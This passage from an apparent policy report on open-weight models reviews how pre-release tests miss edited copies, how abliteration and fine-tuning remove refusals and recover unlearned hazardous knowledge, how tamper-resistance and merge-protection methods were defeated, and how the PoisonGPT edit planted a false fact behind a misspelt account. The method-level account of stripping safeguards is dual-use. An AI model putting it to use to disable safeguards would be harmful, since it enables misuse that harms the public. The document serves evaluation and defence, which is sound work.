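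The costs also suggest that duties after release would be most useful if they fell on hosts and cloud providers. An editor can finish the work in days and disappear, but a company that serves a very large model has to keep paying for hardware. Such duties could reach many users of the largest edited models, including those who don't know who made the edit. They would have much less effect on a 9-billion-weight model run on a home computer.

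## Whether pre-release tests still describe the model people run

A pre-release evaluation measures one set of weights, run with particular software, prompts and tools. These details affect the result even when nobody has edited the model. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. Mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also warned that testing the model through a hosting company's service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

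An abliterated copy of GLM-5.2 is far more like GLM-5.2 than like any other model, so many of the original's test results probably still hold for it. But an edited copy is strictly a different model, one the tests were not run on, and it is hard to know which results still hold.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits, in which the auditor only sends inputs and reads outputs, partly on the grounds that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is a fair claim about a service whose owner runs the same model for everyone, but with an open-weight model it holds only for people who run the file as published. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view of black-box audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

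### Willingness and ability

Some pre-release tests measure whether a model will help with a harmful request, and others measure how well it can do a task. Once someone removes the model's refusals, the first kind of result no longer applies. Ability results mostly still hold, though the edited model sometimes shows an ability that refusals had hidden.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. Even before any edit, then, its willingness to help depended heavily on how the request was framed. CAISI did not test copies with their refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The exploit-building scores are a better guide to edited copies, because the original model was already not refusing those tasks.

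A test can underestimate what a model knows if the model refuses to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss on written questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and gave it more training in biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

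One way around this on multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the start of its reply, and count the most probable letter as its answer. This gives the tester an answer even when the model would have refused in writing.

### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, used that method to compare models before and after someone strips their safeguards. They scored each model on two things. Accuracy is its share of correct answers on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it helps with, from a new set of 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They then multiplied the two:

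effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the stripped model's score minus the original's, where the score is accuracy multiplied by compliance. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered 73% of the biology questions correctly and complied with none of the biological weapons requests, so its score was zero. After abliteration, its accuracy was 74% and its compliance 98%, so its score was 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73. The gap is therefore 0.73, and almost all of it is due to the increase in compliance.

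The table gives the biology results by size, with the last two columns calculated from the rounded figures.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after (%) | Compliance, before and after (%) | Stripped model's score | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57, 56 | 2, 67 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66, 66 | 3, 85 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73, 74 | 0, 98 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82, 82 | 18, 99 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
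| Llama-3.1-405B (fine-tuned) | 85, 85 | 3, 80 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67, 65 | 75, 92 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75, 74 | 43, 99 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81, 81 | 20, 100 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84, 84 | 21, 98 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger, but in the abliteration results it levels off above 8 billion weights for Llama and 32 billion for Qwen. The gap is also an awkward measure of danger, because a model with poor safeguards has a small gap. Llama-3.3-70B has a smaller gap than the 8-billion-weight model only because the original already complied with 18% of the requests. The stripped model's score is more useful to someone deciding whether to publish weights, and among the abliterated models that score rises with size throughout.

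The 405-billion-weight Llama doesn't fit that pattern, probably because the team removed its refusals differently. They couldn't make a good abliterated copy, so they fine-tuned a compressed version on 51 harmful examples. A more thorough edit might have raised its compliance to the level of the 70-billion-weight model.

The score is only a rough proxy for the ability to cause harm. A model that always complied and guessed every answer would get 0.25, since each question has four options. The WMDP questions are harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous ones. Choosing the right option also doesn't show that a model could guide someone through weeks of laboratory work.

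A developer can get some of the same information without attacking its model, by testing the version from before safety training. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish test results from before and after they add safeguards. For an open-weight model, the results from before safeguards are a reasonable first estimate of what an edited copy could do.

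### Why testing with prompts gives a lower bound

A tester who tries 1,000 prompts learns the worst thing the model did in response to those 1,000. Some other prompt might produce something worse, so

worst behaviour found ≤ worst behaviour possible

More testing can raise the left-hand side but can't show that it has reached the right-hand side, because there are more possible prompts of just 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the known universe. Someone with the weights can also change the model itself, which prompting can't do.

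*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) measured how much testing with prompts can miss. Che, Casper and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. Two kinds of tampering disturbed the model's activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on either biology papers or ordinary encyclopedia text.

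The original model scored 70% on WMDP's biology questions. The best version from each of eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. The strongest prompt attack on each raised the scores only to between 27% and 39%, so a tester who used only prompts could have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. The strongest tampering attack raised seven of the eight to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but unlearning had damaged it so much that it struggled to write fluently.

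The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. A single step on 64 examples raised the scores of six of the eight models by more than 25 percentage points. One step could hardly have taught a model that much biology, so the models almost certainly still had the knowledge before the attack.

An attack's success also helped predict how well others would work. Che and colleagues found that three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked across the 65 models. For 64 of the models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. AISI then tried its own attacks, which it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 models. A tampering test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what unknown prompt attacks might achieve, which makes it useful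 for closed models too.

These figures come from 65 models that all derive from one 8-billion-weight model. Most are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they are far from 65 independent cases. A parallel experiment on refusals had only nine models, too few to show a reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. The tampering attacks didn't include merging or abliteration, so the study provides little evidence on whether testing with fine-tuning can substitute for testing with them.

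### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, expertise in reinforcement learning and the means to collect specialist data, but without the resources to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and at hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

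The biology training helped somewhat. The modified model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four tests and trailed it on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open model, with browsing. The hacking training achieved little. Gains on professional-level challenges were within the margin of error, and no model could break into the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools.

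OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk, and the results contributed to its decision to publish. At the time, it rated o3 below its high-risk threshold in both subjects.

The comparison with other open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models the same training. Their estimate of what an attacker could achieve may be too low, because the tools were simple and the training data were fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also didn't try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the main training run. SecureBio provided an outside check on biology, but OpenAI otherwise evaluated its own model.

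A test before release also can't cover what other people build later. Someone may write better software for running the model as an agent, or fine-tune a specialist version that someone else merges with another. The published weights stay the same, but people can do more with them. Because small additions to marginal risk can build up from one release to the next, Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

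### What developers and official testers do now

OpenAI's study is still unusual. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families, and only the gpt-oss report included any tampering tests. The other developers may have run tests without publishing them. A more recent review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), covers 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposes four evaluation practices suited to open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The two reviews reach similar conclusions, but they aren't fully independent because Stephen Casper worked on both.

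Outside testers have filled only part of the gap. CAISI left abliterated copies out of its assessment of GLM-5.2, although it named abliteration as a known weakness. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, did abliterate GLM-5.3, but only after the weights were public. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Those scores are more informative about edited copies than a refusal rate would be, because they measure ability.

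### Cost and where to stop

Developers could reasonably object that worst-case testing has no end, and Casper and colleagues agree that trying every attack would take too much computing. Even a standard fine-tuning attack involves choosing a learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), a number of steps, an algorithm and a set of examples. Five options for each would mean 5⁴ = 625 runs, not counting merging, steering or deleting weights. Researchers don't yet know which of these attacks are redundant.

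Testers don't need to try every method of removing refusals, however. Once a test copy helps with 98% of dangerous requests, another method can add at most two percentage points. One or two successful edits are then enough to show what the model will do without its refusals. The three patterns that Che and colleagues found also suggest that a few different attacks can reveal much of what a longer list would, at least for recovering unlearned knowledge.

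Ability has no such ceiling, but testers can watch for diminishing returns. OpenAI tried several other ways to make gpt-oss better at hacking, such as training it on successful solutions and having it choose among its own suggestions, and none added more than four percentage points. When several quite different methods add little, testers have some reason to stop, though someone may later find a better one.

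The two kinds of test also differ greatly in price. Abliterating GLM-5.3 cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing, while OpenAI's study assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars. It seems reasonable to expect the cheaper test from anyone who releases a large model, and the expensive one only when a stripped copy comes close to a dangerous level of ability. Such a rule would follow the principle in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) that an evaluation should provide enough information to justify its burden, and that regulators should prefer a lighter one if it is equally effective. The paper asks researchers to record both the burden and the effectiveness of their tests, because regulators need both to make that comparison.

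Testing "a few representative edits" is a reliable standard only if the edits work. The standard procedure that Hadetskyi and colleagues used had no effect on Mistral Large, and a developer who got that result could mistake a failed attack for a safe model. Developers also have an incentive not to try very hard to make the edits work. A simple remedy is to publish the test copy's refusal rate next to its ability scores. If the copy still refuses half of all dangerous requests, readers will know the tester hasn't measured the worst case.

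### When to test a derivative again

Refusals need testing again after almost any change, including changes unrelated to safety. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50 examples of safe answers, from a dataset in which many answers are refusals. The model's compliance with requests about biological weapons rose from 0% to 74%, and to 86% with 1,000 such examples. Even compression can weaken the effects of unlearning, according to research cited by Che and colleagues.

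Tests of ability need repeating only after changes that might add or remove an ability, such as substantial training in a new subject or a merge with a specialist model. Abliteration calls for less testing because it usually preserves knowledge scores. But a business should still test an abliterated model on the tasks it will be used for, given the losses in school mathematics and the shift in share predictions described earlier. The business should also test the whole system it will run, including any steering vector.

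Before relying on the compressed GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, which showed that neither the compression nor CAISI's own setup had done much harm. Someone who compresses or lightly edits a model could run the same light check and add a short test of refusals.

That test can be very short if it only needs to catch a large change. A model that complies with 74% of dangerous requests has about a one in 700,000 chance of refusing ten independent requests in a row (0.26¹⁰). Ruling out a small change takes more requests, because a model that refuses 100 out of 100 could plausibly still have a true compliance rate as high as 3%. The requests also need to cover several subjects, because an edit can remove refusals about hacking while leaving those about violence. A short test is also unlikely to find deliberate sabotage that stays hidden until a particular trigger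 appears or the model is later merged with another.

### Testing thousands of derivatives

Casper and colleagues note that thousands of new models may appear on a platform in a day, and that hosts such as Hugging Face struggle to find the ones that break their rules. If a host put all 1,111 of the toolkit's dangerous requests to the 6,500 models tagged as uncensored in July 2026, it would have 7.2 million answers to grade. It would also have to load every model, including some that need a data-centre server. Tampering with each model before testing it would take much more work.

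Most of that tampering would be unnecessary if developers tested stripped copies of their own models first. A reliable result for a stripped GLM-5.3 gives a rough estimate of what every abliterated copy can do, since they all start with the same abilities. A host could then concentrate on derivatives that might exceed the estimate, such as those with extra training in hacking, and on popular models whose publishers say the safeguards are intact. The host would learn little from testing a model labelled "uncensored" for refusals.

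Some of the work could be automated. Egler, Schulman and Carlini built an AI agent that inspects the training data for a fine-tuning job, compares the model before and after, and gives the job a risk score (*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, 2025). They tested it on eight strong attacks and designed it for companies that let customers fine-tune closed models and that hold both the data and the two versions of the model. A public host often has only the finished file, and an abliterated model has no fine-tuning data to inspect. The host could still compare the model with its original if it knew which model that was.

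## Whether safeguards can survive editing

Tests can show what an edited model will do but can't stop anyone from making one, so some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive changes to the weights. A separate filter program shipped with the model doesn't achieve this because, as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone running the model can easily disable it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards, but highly motivated attackers are still a concern.

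Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to bring the computing needed to remove them closer to the amount needed to train the model again. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker won't use a large fraction of the original training budget, since with that much computing they could train their own model without safeguards. A developer could meet this goal by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would be useless, so a fair test has to report how much ability the model loses as well as how long the safeguard lasts.

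To be informative, a claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" also has to specify the attacker's tools and time. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) makes a comparison with residential safes, some of which are certified to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Removing knowledge after training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place, so some methods target the knowledge itself after the main training. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, trains the model on both ordinary and hazardous text. It keeps the activations for ordinary text as they were and pushes those for hazardous text until they are at right angles to their old values. For example, if a hazardous passage used to produce the activation (3, 4), training might move it to (−4, 3). Their dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so later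 layers no longer receive a signal in the old direction.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit breaking to a model with 6.9 billion weights. The method worked well at suppressing hazardous biology knowledge when people could only send prompts, and it had little effect on general ability. But even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid the suppression. This agrees with Che and colleagues' tests of eight unlearning methods. The likely reason is that this kind of safeguard training adds a thin layer of new behaviour, which a 2023 study called a "wrapper", over abilities that are still there.

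### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make unlearning last by attacking the model during training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), works as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model.
2. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back.
3. Measure how confidently the attacked version predicts hazardous text, and calculate which changes to the original weights would leave it less certain.
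4. Make those changes while holding the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to what it was, then return to step 2.

For hazardous knowledge, they repeated the cycle 750 times. Each round reduces a total of two terms:

total = λ × (hazardous ability left after the simulated attack) + (damage on ordinary text)

A larger λ makes the safeguards more resistant to editing but reduces the model's ordinary ability. Tamirisa and colleagues set it to 4 for biology and hacking and to 3 for chemistry.

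They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on a protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. RMU is an earlier unlearning method that does not use the simulated attacks.

| Subject | No safeguard (%) | RMU, before and after attack (%) | TAR, before and after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2, 64.9 | 28.1, 35.2 |
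| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5, 46.0 | 28.4, 27.1 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 29.5, 42.2 | 23.6, 28.6 |

These results were striking in 2024, when many people thought the problem could not be solved. However, TAR also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against the protected model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

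### How the tests overstated durability

Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the published TAR model and found it much weaker than the averages suggest. They ran each attack five times because fine-tuning results depend partly on chance, for instance on the order of the training examples. The original paper had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and the third only partly succeeded. In the reruns, the best attempt with each attack raised the biology score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. An attacker needs only one success, so the best result matters more than the average.

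They found the same weakness in RepNoise, a method that pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. Its designers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, but their test used the examples in a fixed order. With the order shuffled, the worst of five runs at some settings left the model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

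Some of the "unlearned" knowledge remained in the model. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues presented the same questions differently. Its designers released a corrected version without this problem, but it often gave garbled answers even to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

The damage to ordinary abilities was also worse than it had looked. The corrected model scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, down from 74.4% for the original Llama. Its general-knowledge score fell only from 65.7% to 55.0%, so a developer who tested only knowledge would have missed the near-total loss of mathematical ability. The corrected model also answered more harmful requests of other kinds, including 18.8% of one set, compared with 4.3% for the original.

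Qi and colleagues allow that such defences may still make attacks harder, and may protect against careless fine-tuning even if they fail against determined attackers. Their results show that a defence's first reported figures are a poor basis for policy, but they concern only two early methods and don't show that the approach is hopeless. *TamperTest*, a newer testing framework, measures a model throughout an attack instead of only before and after it, which should make defences easier to compare.

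A bigger gap is that these evaluations mostly covered fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that models hardened against fine-tuning remained open to edits that need no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete definition of tamper resistance. A certificate that a model resists fine-tuning therefore does not show that it resists training-free edits.

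### Filtering the training data

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data before training. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology with a two-stage filter. They had a language model list telltale terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific documents on hazardous topics. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms and passed those that contained fewer than two, about 92% of the main training set. In the full version, a small AI classifier reads the rest and discards only those that look hazardous, so a news story about a flu outbreak can stay in. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

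The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training set. The team detected no loss of ability outside biology.

A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer. To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test.

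The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text, which had undone circuit breaking, didn't bring the knowledge back. One kind of attack on the models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores considerably but failed on the other test, so it may have improved their guessing rather than restored their knowledge.

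Filtering training data has an advantage against abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse but can't supply facts the model never learned. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also says that filtering appears more robust than other safeguards, though it calls protective techniques for open-weight models "immature" overall.

Overcoming the resistance still costs far less than retraining the model. The attack used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the model's training data. An attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $70 at the rate implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the figure at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more. They expect finding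 good training material to be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and cover only fairly harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need.

No one has shown that the result holds for large models either. GLM-5.2 has more than 100 times as many weights as the filtered models, which were weaker than other open models of their size and were not trained as chatbots. According to the forum post, no rigorous studies of how tamper resistance changes with scale existed when it was published. Each fine-tuning step costs more on a larger model, but a larger model might also need fewer steps.

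### Where filtering stops working

A model can use information it never learned if someone includes that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant summary came with the question. A model connected to a search engine could presumably find some of the missing material itself.

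Circuit breaking made it harder for the model to use hazardous text, even when the text contained the answer. It also made filtered models more resistant to several other attacks. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore work better together than either does alone, but no combination in the study withstood every attack.

How much the weakness matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model with a search tool may add little, because a person could use the same tool directly. That argument is weaker if the model can explain a paper its user doesn't understand. However, the team designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them using the summary. The test therefore shows that filtered models can read a passage, a much simpler task than guiding someone through laboratory work.

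Besides keeping the models ignorant, the team tried teaching them false facts. It had an AI model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added the results to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering training data seems to suit some dangers much better than others. Two 2025 studies found that models trained without toxic and otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers can filter out precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small share of the training documents. In their account, a tendency to be rude or to go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and a model may even need some exposure to bad behaviour to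 learn to avoid it.

The same reasoning suggests that filtering would work poorly against hacking. A model learns to find a flaw in a program from much the same code, manuals and discussions that teach it to fix one. A developer could leave out published accounts of attacks, but removing everything that contributes to hacking ability would produce a model that can't program. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss partly supports this view, since most of the model's failures at hacking came from general weaknesses. TAR's low score on the hacking questions is also weak evidence of protection, because answering multiple-choice questions about hacking is a different skill from breaking into a computer.

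### Making models hard to merge

Other researchers have tried to prevent one kind of edit, merging. Ideally, a protected model would work normally by itself but fail when anyone combines it with another. These researchers usually worry that someone will blend a specialist model into a product without permission, though Jang and colleagues also mention merges that bypass safety training.

MergeGuard, a method from Chen and colleagues, first fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights, which spreads what the model has learned across many small ones. It then partly reverses the fine-tuning in selected weights, leaving unchanged the layers the model most depends on. This does little harm to the model's performance, but its task vector no longer combines well with others.

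In tests on eight image tasks, MergeGuard cut the average accuracy of merged models from 84.5% to 40.3%, well below the 65.1% that the original model averaged without fine-tuning. It also cut the score of a merged Gemma 2 language model on school mathematics problems from 69.6% to 1.5%. Chen and colleagues say the protected model itself loses less than 1.5%, but their image-task results show an average loss of about 1.8 percentage points and losses of more than 4 points on two tasks.

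Jang and colleagues' method, TRAP², exploits the fact that merging usually changes the size of a task vector, as averaging does. TRAP² therefore trains the model to do well with its task vector at full strength and badly at any other strength, by minimising

error at full strength − λ × error at other strengths

On one image model, the protection left average accuracy unchanged at 88.1%. When the researchers merged a protected specialist with seven unprotected ones, average accuracy was between 23% and 42%, depending on the merging rule. That was below both the original model's 42.5% and the 48% to 55% for merges without protection. Each training step took 1.72 times as long with protection, although training often needed fewer steps.

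These protections work the same way whoever does the merging, so someone with the owner's permission gets the same broken model as someone without it. Jang and colleagues found that merging with a protected model often damaged the other model's abilities too. They leave merges with permission to future work and suggest that, for now, owners attach a note saying the model is meant to be used by itself. Protection could also interfere with safety repairs such as SafeMERGE.

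There is little evidence that safeguards hold up against a determined editor. Chen and colleagues tried two ways around MergeGuard and recovered average accuracies of 64.6% and 51.8%. The better result only matched the original model, so most of the specialist skill was still missing. Jang and colleagues tested TRAP² against editors who have some relevant data and use it to choose the mixture or repair the result. The most successful attempt reached 49.2%, compared with 73.8% for the same procedure without protection. These results are encouraging, but both teams were testing their own defences.

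Earlier protections against merging have performed poorly in tests by other researchers. *Model Unmerging* (2025) reports that merges of models protected by PaRaMS could often recover up to 95% of their performance. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, restored up to 97% of an unprotected merge's performance against several such protections, which did not include the newer MergeGuard and TRAP². Neither of these two methods has a published result on refusals, and neither aims to prevent abliteration or steering.

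### Steering by owners and by everyone else

The problem with merge protection is one case of the wider conflict Hoscilowicz describes between authorised and unauthorised steering. Builders need a lot of control over a model's behaviour to make it safe, but attackers must have very little if it is to be secure. With an open-weight model, both groups have the same file and can use the same techniques on it.

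Making a model more useful may worsen the conflict. In Hoscilowicz's test of prompt additions, the gap between the best and worst behaviour was 79 percentage points for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 and 35 for its base model. A model that follows instructions well also follows bad ones well, unless its training teaches it to tell them apart. Edits by a model's owner can also do damage. The steering vectors that Li and colleagues tested weakened some refusals and caused more refusals of harmless prompts.

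In principle, a developer could distribute a model in encrypted form, so that people could run it on their own machines but not change it. Hoscilowicz explains that computing on encrypted numbers is still orders of magnitude slower, which makes it impractical for large models. He regards models trained to break when fine-tuned as a deterrent at best. He concludes that the only widely used solution is to keep the weights private and offer the model through an interface.

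That conclusion is a little too pessimistic for narrow kinds of knowledge. A hospital could fine-tune a filtered model on its own records, change its tone or reduce its unnecessary refusals without restoring the missing virology. The hospital would give up one subject but could still change nearly everything else about the model. For a model's willingness to help, or for a skill as broad as programming, no comparable method separates the changes an owner wants from those an attacker wants.

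### Consequences for release decisions and later duties

Filtering training data partly answers the objection that judging a release by its edited copies would simply cap the ability of open models. A developer could pass a test for hazardous biology by leaving that knowledge out of the training data, and still publish a model that is good at everything else. The objection remains strong for hacking, because no safeguard yet gives developers a similar option. A regulator who accepts a claim of tamper resistance should also ask for repeated attacks by outsiders, including edits that involve no training, and for a broad test of how the safeguard has affected the model.

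Supporters of open weights can argue that filtering is a reason to publish more models, since a model without dangerous knowledge should add less marginal risk. They can also argue that openness helped correct TAR's results, because Qi and colleagues could examine the actual model. But open release also limits what filtering can achieve. If an equally capable unfiltered model is already public, an attacker will use that one, and filtering the next release protects nobody until the unfiltered models are out of date.

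Duties on editors and deployers remain necessary under any of these defences. A business that fine-tunes a filtered model can reasonably expect the gap in the model's knowledge to persist, but it can't assume the same of refusals or of unlearning applied after training. If it connects the model to a search engine or a library of scientific papers, it supplies knowledge the developer left out, and it is the party that can control which documents the model can reach. To control this well, it needs to know what the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they filtered or how they checked that it worked.

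## Whether an edited model can be traced to its source

A business that wants to know what a developer filtered out of a model, or how the model did in testing, first has to establish which model it has. It needs to know whether the file is exactly the one the developer published, which released models it descends from, and whether it still behaves as they did. An abliterated copy of GLM-5.2, for example, descends from GLM-5.2, but the file has been altered and the model no longer refuses, so someone who proves its descent learns almost nothing about its refusals.

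### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same result. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights, anyone who downloads a copy can compute its hash and compare the two. A digital signature adds evidence of who published the file. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

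Comparing hashes shows whether two model files are identical, but not how they differ. Changing one of GLM-5.2's 753 billion weights changes about half the bits in the hash, and so does abliterating the model or saving the same weights in another number format. A hash can't link a derivative to its parent, because their hashes are no more alike than those of any two different files.

In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed how easily an altered model could pass for the original. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, and called the result PoisonGPT. The editing method, ROME, changes a single fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the weights. The model otherwise behaved normally, and its accuracy on the ToxiGen test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Mithril uploaded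 it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

A hash would have exposed PoisonGPT only to a user who had the correct hash from the real EleutherAI. A signature alone would not have been enough, because the owner of the misspelt account could have signed the file with their own valid key.

A matching hash can also mislead if it covers only a compressed version of the model. Compression rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. If those values include 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, weights of 0.50 and 0.53 both become 0.5. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a way to store new knowledge in changes too small to affect the rounding. Two parties, working from separate collections of text, each added facts to the same released model, and the combined model recalled 86.6% of them. Compressing it again gave exactly the released values. To rule out such changes, an inspector has to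 hash the weights that the computer runs.

### What a similarity score misses

To trace descent, an inspector has to compare the models' weights. The simplest method treats each model's weights as one long list and calculates the cosine similarity between the lists. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that does this on samples of the weights and also makes other comparisons. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

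Abliteration barely lowers such a score. Suppose a matrix W has 4,096 output dimensions and uses them all evenly, so that each direction accounts for 1/4,096 of |W|², the sum of its squared weights. Removing one direction leaves a matrix W′ with

|W′|² = (1 − 1/4,096) × |W|²

The part removed is at right angles to the part that remains, so the dot product of W and W′ is just |W′|². Dividing by the two lengths gives

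cosine similarity = |W′|² / (|W| × |W′|) = |W′| / |W| = √(1 − 1/4,096) ≈ 0.9999

Even if the matrix used the refusal direction ten times as heavily as the average direction, the score would be about 0.999. The score for the whole model would usually be higher still, because abliteration often leaves most matrices unchanged. A high score therefore makes it easy to show that the edited model came from the original, but it reveals almost nothing about the change in behaviour, since a harmless fine-tune could easily score lower than an edit that removes every refusal.

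Bin Adil and Aamir encountered a similar problem with a real model. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2, had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent. Their tool identified the right parent but classified the fine-tune as a copy in another number format, because the formats differed and the tool's rule for copies accepts any similarity above 0.999. An abliterated model in a new format could get the same label.

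Subtracting the parent's weights from the copy's would reveal the rank-one difference described earlier, but someone would still have to run the copy on harmful requests to find out how many it refuses.

### Testing descent from the weights

A similarity score between two models means little without the scores of unrelated models for comparison. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

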